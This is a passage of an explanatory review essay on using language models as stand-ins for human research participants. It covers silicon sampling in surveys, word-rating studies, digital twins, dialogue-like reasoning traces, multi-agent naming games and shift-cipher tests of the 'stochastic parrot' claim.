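The 100 people are bitterly divided, which the average does not show, while the model's answers form a mild consensus that none of those people shares. This error also affects experiments. Suppose a leaflet raises the average by half a point in both samples. That is a quarter of a standard deviation for the people and 1.12 for the model. A researcher would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, but a pilot study on the model would suggest that 13 were enough.

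In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer". Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies (ANES), but they varied less than people's did. Regressions, which estimate how much a rating changes with one trait, such as party or age, when the others are held constant, often gave different results on the synthetic data. This could happen if the model gives too much weight to one trait in the persona. If it makes all Republicans a little too Republican and all Democrats a little too Democratic, the errors cancel in the average but inflate the estimated effect of party.

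The spread of answers can disappear entirely on questions of fact. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai repeated a study of the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many people's guesses to average out near the truth. In the classic 1907 case, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The middle guess was within 1 per cent of the true weight, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. Aher and colleagues had models simulate people answering questions such as how many bones an adult has. With the most advanced models, the middle half of the simulated crowd gave exactly the right number every time. The researchers call this "hyper-accuracy distortion". Post-training probably contributes to it, since developers reward correct answers even when a realistic character would not know them.

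More recent comparisons with surveys have not removed these doubts. In 2025 the pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey company Verasight compared several models with a real poll. According to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the public's answers on Trump's approval and on voting for Congress by 4 to 23 percentage points. They also almost never said "don't know", whereas about 3 per cent of people did. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points. It reached 30 points for Pacific Islanders, but that figure means little because a survey of 2,000 Americans would include only about ten of them, and its margin of error for the group would be just as large.

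Verasight sells access to human respondents, so it has an interest in such results. However, it let outside researchers choose the questions for a later comparison with 2,000 adults. Morris and Leff reported in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that synthetic samples failed again, on non-political topics too. In January 2026, academics without that interest reached similar conclusions. Shor, Kennedy and Austin's *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* compared 18 models with a large American election survey. The models differed greatly in accuracy, did poorly on subgroups and were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The weakness on subgroups is especially damaging because the main attraction of silicon sampling was its ability to reproduce them.

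### How many people one model is worth

Even if models don't reproduce the spread of human responses well, they may still estimate the average well. Psychologists often need only an average, for example when they collect ratings of how concrete or pleasant a word is before using it in an experiment. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, measured how many people's ratings must be averaged to do better than GPT-4.

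Trott treated published ratings, each an average over many people, as the right answers. GPT-4 rated the same words once each, at a temperature of 0. Trott then recruited new participants, averaged their ratings in groups of increasing size, starting with one person, and found the smallest group whose average followed the published ratings more closely than GPT-4's ratings did.

| What people rated | GPT-4's correlation with the published ratings | An average person's | People needed to beat GPT-4 |
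|---|---|---|---|
| How related two uses of a word are, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| How concrete a word is | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| How far a word's form resembles its meaning | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |
| How positive or negative a word is | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

GPT-4 therefore did better than a typical individual on all four tasks, but it could replace only a small group of people. The figure of 11 is the least certain. Trott had 142 usable participants for that task, or about eight for each of the 17 word lists, so he could average 11 people's ratings only for the few lists that had that many. The results also depend on the measure of correlation, which in the table compares rank orders. With the other common measure, which compares the ratings themselves, one person was as good as GPT-4 at judging relatedness, and no group size available in the data beat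 it at judging positivity.

Trott also combined GPT-4's ratings with those of a few people. This usually worked better than using either alone, and it cost much less than recruiting more people. He estimated that beating GPT-4 with people alone cost almost ten times as much for concreteness and over thirty times as much for positivity.

A model's lack of variety helps in this kind of study. Researchers want to average away the quirks in each person's ratings, and GPT-4's single rating already seems to lack many of them. For the same reason, Trott warns that models may be ill suited to research on how individuals differ.

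### A typical person or a random one

In economics, a representative agent is an imaginary consumer whose choices match those of the whole economy. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, asks whether a language model is such an agent, a random draw from the population, or a collection of identities that a prompt can call up. Which statistics make sense depends on which of these the model is.

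If the model is a representative agent, its answer is one estimate of what is typical. Treating a thousand such answers as a thousand people would be pseudoreplication. Researchers can tell how good the estimate is only by comparing it with human data, as Trott did.

If each answer is a random draw from the population, the spread is informative and the usual margins of error apply, although, as with the hundred conversations, they leave out any difference between the model and the public. The expected squared error of an average is

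bias² + σ² / n,

where σ² is the variance of the answers and n is their number, and a larger sample shrinks only the second part. Suppose half the public supports a law, but the model's answers favour it 54 per cent of the time. A hundred answers would give about 54 per cent, plus or minus ten points, a range that includes the truth. Ten thousand answers would give 54 per cent plus or minus one, and the researcher would confidently rule out the correct figure.

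Silicon sampling treats the model as a collection of identities. The researcher has to choose the identities, weight them by their share of the real population, and check the model's answers for each group separately, because the bias in one group's answers can't be inferred from the bias in another's.

Liang draws on experiments by Mei and colleagues, who had models play economic games for which there is extensive human data. The models' choices varied far less than people's. Human choices also formed several peaks, as they would if there were distinct types of player, while the models' choices usually formed one. This counts against the idea that a model's answers are random draws from the human population. However, Mei and colleagues also found that a model's choice was, on average, more common among people than a randomly chosen person's choice was. Liang points out that a model that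 always made the most common human choice would score highest on this measure, so a high score is what a representative agent would produce.

Assigning identities to models changes how they play. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Models that Mei and colleagues told to act as mathematicians accepted as little as $1 out of $100, which is the optimal choice in game theory, while models told to act as legislators mostly demanded $50. This doesn't show that real mathematicians and legislators play this way, because a model could produce the same contrast from stereotypes.

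Averaging also tests whether a model's answers behave like independent draws from a varied population. If they do, their errors should partly cancel, and larger crowds should be more accurate. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compared crowds of people with crowds of GPT-4o answers at recognising emotions. GPT-4o started ahead, but the human crowds improved steeply as they grew and overtook it. The GPT-4o crowds improved only slightly on one task and not at all on the other, because repeated answers from one model share the same mistakes.

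Different models share fewer errors than repeated answers from the same model do. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 human forecasters. With only 31 questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, it counts each model, rather than each answer, as one member of the crowd, which fits the evidence better.

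### Questions that are new to the model

Simulated samples are most useful for questions that nobody has yet asked people. In a well-known argument for using them, Dillion and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. But the scenarios came from published studies, so the model might have seen them, or very similar text, in training.

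Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 of the scenarios, changing a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, so that the meaning changed much more than the text did. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and compared their ratings with those of four models. The table gives average ratings before and after the rewording for people and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

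| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
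| Helping a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

The wheelchair scenario suggests that people also overlook small changes, since they should not have rated pushing someone into traffic positively. A perfect simulation would therefore reproduce some carelessness, but the models overlooked far more than people did. As with Ullman's altered theory-of-mind stories, newer models may well notice the changed words, and none of the four models that Schröder and colleagues tested was a reasoning model. Their method will remain useful even if the result changes, because anyone can write new alterations for each new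 model and collect human ratings of them.

### Centaur and digital twins

One of the four models was Centaur, an attempt to build a simulated participant. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychological experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Binz and colleagues claimed that it could simulate human behaviour in any experiment a researcher can describe in words.

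Rating moral scenarios is such an experiment, so it is a fair test of the claim. Centaur's ratings moved by 1.25 points after the rewording, hardly more than the 1.18 points for the Llama model it was made from, and both moved much less than people's ratings. Fine-tuning seems to have taught Centaur how people behave in certain kinds of experiment, but not to respond to changes in meaning as people do. Bowers and colleagues add that Centaur isn't bound by the limits of human thinking, so it can behave in ways no person could, and that it is unclear how anyone would derive a psychological theory from it. The last objection matters to psychologists who want an explanation, but not to a company that only wants to know which package customers will choose.

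A digital twin is a simulated respondent based on detailed information about one real person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts, which provide much more information than a line about age and party. The twins matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the twins would get 68 per cent right. Dividing by people's own consistency makes sense because a twin can't be expected to predict random changes in their answers.

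Twins that predict individuals accurately can still misrepresent the population. Suppose 100 people have indistinguishable interviews, and 70 of them would answer yes to a question. A twin that always gives the likelier answer will match 70 of the people, but the simulated survey will show all 100 saying yes. If each twin instead says yes with a probability of 0.7, the total will be about right, but only about 58 per cent of the individual answers will match (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A researcher cannot get the best result on both measures, so high individual accuracy does not guarantee a realistic spread of answers.

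### Replacing people or preparing to ask them

Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that the hope of replacing human participants with models rests on six fallacies: equating token prediction with human intelligence, assuming that a model represents the average human, treating a match with human data as an explanation of that data, anthropomorphising models, treating identities as if they had fixed essences, and regarding models as a direct view of the human mind.

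The first of these charges, which Lin supports by arguing that models have no minds, matters less to pollsters, who need only the right distribution of answers and could accept it from a mindless system. The charge about the average human is more serious for them. Developers train models to be more knowledgeable and helpful than an average person, which fits the perfect answers about bones. The charge about identities applies directly to silicon sampling. If a prompt says only "I am a Black woman", the model may answer as though her race and gender settled her opinions, which would remove the disagreements among Black women that a survey is supposed to measure.

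Lin instead proposes using models as simulators that complement human participants, and checking them against human data. Harding and colleagues object, and Schröder and colleagues agree, that a researcher who has to collect human answers to validate the simulated ones could simply use the human answers. The objection holds for a one-off survey, but it is weaker when a small human sample can validate a much larger simulated one, as when a psychologist has people rate 100 words and a model rate 10,000. Even then, the check covers only that kind of question. Trott's results differed several-fold between word-rating tasks that look much the same.

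Argyle and colleagues suggested using GPT-3 before a human study, to try out wordings and find relationships worth testing. Their own experiment with four-word lists cost $29. A mistake at that stage does little harm, because the human study can still correct it. In *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) again insist that the aim is to learn about real people. A simulated pilot can show that a question is ambiguous or that an answer option is missing. Researchers should not use it to decide how many people to recruit, since that number depends on how much people differ, and will be too small if the simulated answers vary too little.

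## Arguing reasoning traces and interacting agents: the model as a group

In silicon sampling, the group is the people who wrote the training text, whose opinions a model may be able to reproduce. Researchers also use the word "group" for several voices that seem to argue with one another within a single output, and for several running instances of a model that exchange messages.

These senses of "group" are easy to confuse because human groups often do better than individuals, and each kind of model group seems likely to have the same advantage. But people in a human group have different memories and tend to make different mistakes. The voices in one output come from one instance, which can draw on everything written so far, so no voice has information of its own. Separate instances can have private memories, but if they run on the same weights, they share many of their mistakes. *When Models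 Choose the Question* (2026) likewise separates debate simulated within one model from debate among agents, and warns that agents that coordinate well may lose their diversity.

### Dialogue in a single trace

Reasoning traces often read like a discussion, with questions, objections and changes of mind. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that this helps explain why reasoning models do well. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary assistants. The assistants included DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, which share base models with the two reasoning models.

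Kim and colleagues used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four behaviours in each trace: asking a question and then answering it, changing perspective, expressing a conflict ("Wait, that can't be right") and reconciling conflicting views. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the reasoning models' traces contained each behaviour more than once. Longer traces have more room for these behaviours, so the researchers adjusted for length. They also compared models on the same problems.

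| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Change of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | No significant difference listed | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 also showed most of these behaviours more often on harder problems. Gemini's counts seem reasonably reliable, since they agreed fairly well with a human rater's and very well with GPT-5.2's.

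To identify distinct voices, Gemini estimated how many perspectives each trace contained and assigned every word to one of them. It also filled in a short Big Five questionnaire for each perspective and described its expertise. In a chemistry trace it found five perspectives, including a disagreeable "critical verifier" who rechecked earlier assumptions. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, estimates from a chart that the reasoning models averaged about 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models about 1.4.

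Kim and colleagues checked this method on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. Gemini assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69 per cent when there were four.

However, every debate had at least two speakers, so the check shows that Gemini can tell different people apart, but not that it would find only one voice when one person thinks aloud. A chemist working alone might also say "wait, this isn't benzene" and start again. If Gemini found three perspectives in her transcript, 2.9 would be a normal count for one careful reasoner. The personality scores are even less well supported, because Kim and colleagues did not check them against the debaters' real personalities.

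### Steering and training

Kim and colleagues tested whether dialogue improves reasoning by steering a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. A sparse autoencoder had found 32,768 features in one of the model's layers, and they chose one that responds to words like "Oh!" in conversation, which they interpret as a marker of surprise. They then had the model solve 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

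Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening it also made all four conversational behaviours more frequent, and the model checked its result against the target about six more times per trace. In one example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it broke the rules by bringing in numbers such as 2.5. With steering, it tried different combinations, often starting with "Wait" or "Another idea", until it reached (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

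Kim and colleagues also steered the model with randomly chosen features. Accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher with conversational features than with non-conversational ones. Being related to conversation therefore seems to help a little, but most of the 28-point gain must come from something more specific to the "Oh!" feature.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent. Questions and conflicts became more frequent, even though the training did not reward them. Changes of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation hardly increased.

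They then fine-tuned one copy of the base model on 500 dialogues between invented characters, and another on monologues that solved the same puzzles. Both copies then went through the reward training. After 40 steps, the dialogue model solved about 38 per cent of puzzles and the monologue model 28 per cent, but the two Qwen models ended up almost equally accurate. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, the dialogue model was still well ahead at step 150, solving 40 per cent of puzzles against the monologue model's 18 per cent.

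The LessWrong essay describes the comparison between dialogue and monologue as perhaps the strongest evidence that dialogue itself helps. But the two sets of examples seem to differ in more than the number of voices. In the sample dialogue, one character reaches 20, notices that the target is 32, and the other starts to recalculate. The sample monologue goes straight to the answer. The dialogue model may therefore have learned to recover from a false start. A third set of examples, in which one voice makes and corrects the same mistakes, would distinguish between the two explanations.

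The dialogue model also learned to spot false political headlines faster than a model without the extra fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues do not report how the monologue model did on this task, so the advantage may come from training on worked solutions in any format.

### Several reasoners, a style or a search

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Their results can be interpreted in at least three ways.

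If the model contains several reasoners, each voice should correspond to something distinct inside the network. The closest evidence is that steering with the "Oh!" feature activated about 316 more personality-related features and 391 more expertise-related ones per trace, after adjusting for length. But Kim and colleagues classify 15,436 of the 32,768 features as related to expertise, so almost any text that was more varied would activate more of them. A better test would be to find the activity associated with the critical verifier, suppress it, and see whether the checking disappears while the other voices continue as before.

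The model may instead be one reasoner that learned a conversational style from its training text. But the conversation seems to be more than a style, because strengthening it doubled accuracy and rewarding correct answers made it more common.

Researchers can still mistake features that respond to style for features that respond to reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. They inserted a few words typical of reasoning into unrelated passages. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features. For the remaining features they examined, they constructed non-reasoning texts that activated the features and rewordings of real reasoning that did not.

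They also give a mathematical explanation. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many features at once. Suppose every piece of reasoning contains the word "wait", which always produces the same activation pattern, while the rest of the reasoning varies along *n* other directions. If *b* is the typical size of the varying part and λ the strength of the penalty, the share of its squared size that survives is, in an idealised case, at most

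√(2/π) × exp(−u² / 2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

When λ is half of *b*, this limit is 48 per cent for 16 directions and 0.3 per cent for 144. The pattern for "wait" is much easier to preserve, so someone looking for a reasoning feature is likely to find a feature for a word that accompanies reasoning instead.

But a word can affect what follows it. After "Wait", the most likely continuation is a check or a new attempt, and making many attempts is a good way to solve Countdown puzzles. On this third reading, the dialogue is a search procedure. This explains why changes of perspective declined late in training, since a better solver needs fewer restarts. It also explains why reconciliation hardly increased, since attempts at a puzzle are alternatives and only one has to work.

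The search reading also has difficulties. Kim and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of the effect of steering came through checking, backtracking and similar strategies, although counting these strategies may miss much of the search. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million traces and found that changes of reasoning strategy were rare, did not become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy. Artificially triggering a change helped when the model was very uncertain. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro may have counted larger changes than Kim and colleagues, which would explain why the two studies disagree about training. The benefit for uncertain models is consistent with search helping mainly when the first approach isn't working.

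The search reading explains most of the results with the fewest assumptions. However, the causal experiments used models with 3 or 8 billion weights and mostly one kind of puzzle, so they give little information about how much dialogue helps larger models with other problems.

### How far to trust a trace

A trace affects the answer, as with the mug in twenty questions, because the network reads it while producing later tokens. But the network also performs calculations that never appear in the text, and it can recall an answer and then write a justification that had no part in producing it. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proposes that this is why, when copies of a model debate, their answers can stay correct while their stated reasons drift from the evidence towards the group's consensus.

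Researchers can test whether a model uses a step in its reasoning by changing that step and letting the model continue. If the answer changes accordingly, the model used the step. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the change.

The same method could test whether the voices matter. A researcher could rewrite a trace in one neutral voice, keeping every calculation and failed attempt, and have the model continue from there. If the model did equally well, the attempts would matter more than the conversation. Until someone does this, we can count the voices in the text, but it is only a hypothesis that the model's computation also involves several voices.

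### Groups of separate agents

Researchers can also create a group by having several instances of a model interact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues in which instances proposed answers and criticised each other's reasoning over several rounds. This made their final answers to mathematical and factual questions more accurate. But interaction can produce a preference that the individual instances do not have.

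Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each turn, two randomly drawn agents each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. The agents remember only their last five encounters, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole group. Flint and colleagues used eleven word pairs, such as "her" and "his", and the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. All agents in a group ran on the same model.

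An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories, counting the empty one. Flint and colleagues recorded the probability of each word for every memory, which let them simulate very large groups without running the model each time. They checked these simulations against direct runs of the models.

In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. It could strengthen a preference, as when Llama agents that already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" even more often. It could create a preference where single agents had none. It could also reverse a preference, as when a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay" but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The effect of interaction also differed between models. All four had nearly the same initial preference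 between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi agents tended towards "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents towards "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60 per cent of simulations, groups of 10 in 72 per cent, groups of 100 in 98 per cent and groups of 1,000 in nearly all. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never reached agreement.

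Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning a gap between the group's choice and its members' preferences. A group can be misaligned in this sense without doing anything people would object to.

### Why one agent's preference is not enough

A simpler game shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose each agent starts with a 40 per cent chance of choosing word A. Agents that match repeat their word, while agents that don't match each choose A next time with a probability of 0.6. In a very large group, if a share *x* chooses A in one round, the share in the next is

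x² + 2x(1 − x) × 0.6.

A's share rises from 40 per cent to 45, 50 and 55 per cent in the first three rounds and eventually approaches 100, so a very large group always settles on A even though a single agent is more likely to choose B. A pair settles on A only about 49 per cent of the time, because both agents may choose B at the start and then repeat it.

Asking one agent for its preference reveals the 40 per cent but not the 0.6 that describes how it responds to a mismatch. In Flint and colleagues' game, the same question reveals only one of 1,365 probabilities. A researcher who measures all of them and knows how the agents meet can predict the group's behaviour, and Flint and colleagues solved the equations for very large groups. But this works only because the game is small. Agents that write freely to each other can have far too many histories to measure in advance, so researchers have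 to run the group to see what it does.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that an earlier naming-game study cannot distinguish real group effects from what the models learned about such games in training. The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models, which is hard to explain by familiarity with the game alone. The objection is serious for researchers who want to learn how human conventions arise, but it matters less to a company that runs many agents, because a habit learned in training can still lead the agents to a biased decision.

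### What a group study has to measure

Tests need to vary the size of the group, since a test with 5 agents may miss a reversal that appears at 6. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives*, recommend also studying who interacts with whom, how relationships develop over repeated encounters, and how individuals differ. Flint and colleagues held most of this fixed, since any agent could meet any other and all ran on the same model. When they had agents give short reasons for their choices, larger groups again had stronger biases, but they have not yet fully tested whether reversals also occur in this version.

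Such studies quickly become expensive as groups grow, because 24 agents form 276 possible pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500. Researchers also have to check that a group effect does not depend on incidental choices, a requirement that Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) set out in *Conversable Complexity*. Flint and colleagues, for example, randomised the order in which the prompt listed the two words, as survey researchers do with answer options.

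The unit of analysis also changes from the agent to the group, because agents that have influenced one another are not independent. A thousand simulations with 24 agents each therefore provide a thousand observations of group behavior, not 24,000. As with repeated questionnaires, the sample size for conclusions about language models in general is the number of models, here four.

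## Ciphers and rare tasks: the model as a stochastic parrot

Barrie and Törnberg suspected that agents in a naming game were reproducing material about such games from their model's training data. People who call language models stochastic parrots extend this suspicion to all of the models' output.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training text "without any reference to meaning", and that readers find the result coherent because they are used to text whose author meant something by it. Much of the paper was about other problems, such as the cost of ever larger models and the biases in web text that nobody has examined. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the claim about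 meaning was only one part of a broad critique, and that people later turned the phrase into a general theory of what language models are.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The claim about meaning goes back to a thought experiment that Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the first islander in the second one's place.

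The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can reply that it's a great idea, because replies like that have followed similar messages. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to defend herself with only a few sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment has access only to the words. They conclude that a system cannot learn what words mean from text alone, however much text it is given.

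One objection is that the octopus has read only two people's messages, while language models are trained on text that includes survival manuals. A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears. This is evidence against the prediction that the octopus will be useless in an emergency, but not against Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which allows a system to give perfect advice without understanding it.

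### Three claims and how to test them

People now use "stochastic parrot" for at least three claims. The first is that words mean nothing to a model because they aren't connected to the world, which philosophers call a lack of grounding. The second is that a model merely copies. The third is that a model fails when a task differs too much from its training text.

Researchers can test the claim about copying by searching the training text for a model's output. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, so the question is how often. Lin recommends checking whether an output is a copy or near copy before treating it as one. To test the claim about unfamiliar tasks, researchers can compare a model's results on tasks that are rare in the training text with its results on common ones.

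The claim about grounding is testable only if its defenders say what an ungrounded system will be unable to do. Bender and Koller did so. For example, they thought that no model trained purely on text could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", but GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers the same year. If a defender replies that the model still doesn't understand addition, and that no answer it gives could show otherwise, the dispute is about the definition of understanding, which experiments cannot settle.

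### Shift ciphers

The best-known test of the claim about unfamiliar tasks is in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). "Autoregression" here means predicting the next word from the words before it. McCoy and colleagues do not call models parrots, but they also start from the idea that a model's training to predict internet text should show in everything it does.

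One of their tasks uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter of a message with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". To decode the message, the reader moves each letter back 13 places.

People online use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Since 13 is half the alphabet, the same shift both encodes and decodes. Few people have reason to use a shift of 2 or 12, and McCoy and colleagues report that 13 is over 100 times as common online as 12. Someone who understands the cipher can use any shift, so a large difference in accuracy between shifts would suggest that a model depends on how often it has seen each one.

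McCoy and colleagues also predicted that a model would decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones, even with the same cipher. They derived this from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded text, and the second is how likely the answer is as English. If a reader applies the cipher perfectly, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so the second factor matters only when the reader is unsure.

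Suppose the coded text is "fgnl ureb", which means "stay hero". An imperfect decoder rates "stay hero" as 20 times as good a fit as "stay here". But if "stay here" is 1,000 times as common in English, the odds favour the wrong answer by 50 to 1. If the message had been "stay here", the same decoder would have been right almost every time.

### GPT-4's accuracy

McCoy and colleagues tested models on eleven tasks, including counting, sorting and multiplication. The table gives some of GPT-4's results. In Pig Latin, a children's language game, speakers move the first consonants of a word to its end and add "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". The rare version uses a different rule of the same kind.

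| Task | What varied | Accuracy when likely or common | Accuracy when unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a reversed list of words in order | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding a shift of 13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of the game | 42% | 23% |

The difference between encoding and decoding fits the explanation well. GPT-4 has to produce ordinary English when it decodes a likely sentence, but when it encodes one it has to produce gibberish, which is unlikely text whatever the message. Even the higher of its encoding scores was therefore well below the higher of its decoding scores.

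These results count against the claim that models merely copy. Almost nobody has posted the unlikely test sentences in cipher, so a system that could only copy would decode almost none of them, but GPT-4 decoded 13 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), suggests that people who see models as statistical next-word predictors should find it remarkable that the models can use the cipher at all.

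McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do the harder ones. They mostly asked for an answer directly, although they knew that asking a model to reason first would improve its accuracy. The comparison is fair because they treated likely and unlikely sentences alike, but the 13 per cent may not be the limit of GPT-4's ability.

Being influenced by likelihood is also not unique to stochastic parrots. A person reading smudged handwriting relies on what the writer probably meant, and is right to do so under Bayes' rule. GPT-4 stands out because it was uncertain about a procedure in which every step has one right answer. Someone with a pencil can decode a strange sentence as reliably as an ordinary one by working letter by letter.

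### Reasoning models and better instructions

Reasoning models can also work letter by letter in their reasoning traces. In 2024, McCoy's group repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely, and it wrote shorter traces in those cases.

Newer work suggests that models struggle partly because they don't know how to start. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a model works out a strategy for a type of task and turns it into instructions. The paper cites 2024 research by Prabhakar and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on rarer ones. The new instructions helped most with the rarer shifts, possibly because they spelled out what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. They also helped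 weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its lowest setting. The gains were uneven, though. On a shift of 10, Llama improved noticeably but GPT-4o got worse.

If a few lines of instruction improve a model's performance on a rare shift, the model already had much of the ability and was failing to use it. Psychologists draw this distinction between competence and performance when they study children. How often a shift appears in the training text may then affect which procedure a model starts, as well as how well it can carry that procedure out.

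A chatbot that can run computer code could decode any shift perfectly by writing a short program. Lin would say that this is evidence about the deployed system, while McCoy and colleagues were studying the model inside it. Knowing about the system is enough for someone who only wants messages decoded, but anyone studying what next-word training produces has to turn the tools off.

### Asking about random letters

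If a model is more familiar with some shifts, it should favour them even when the text gives no evidence for any particular shift. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tested this in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* by showing models random strings of letters and asking which shift had produced them. No shift fits a random string better than another, so a model without preferences would give all 26 possible answers the same probability.

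For each string, they recorded the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a given shift and the probability of a reference shift. Their estimate of the model's underlying preference is

u = Σ y(i) / (m + τσ²),

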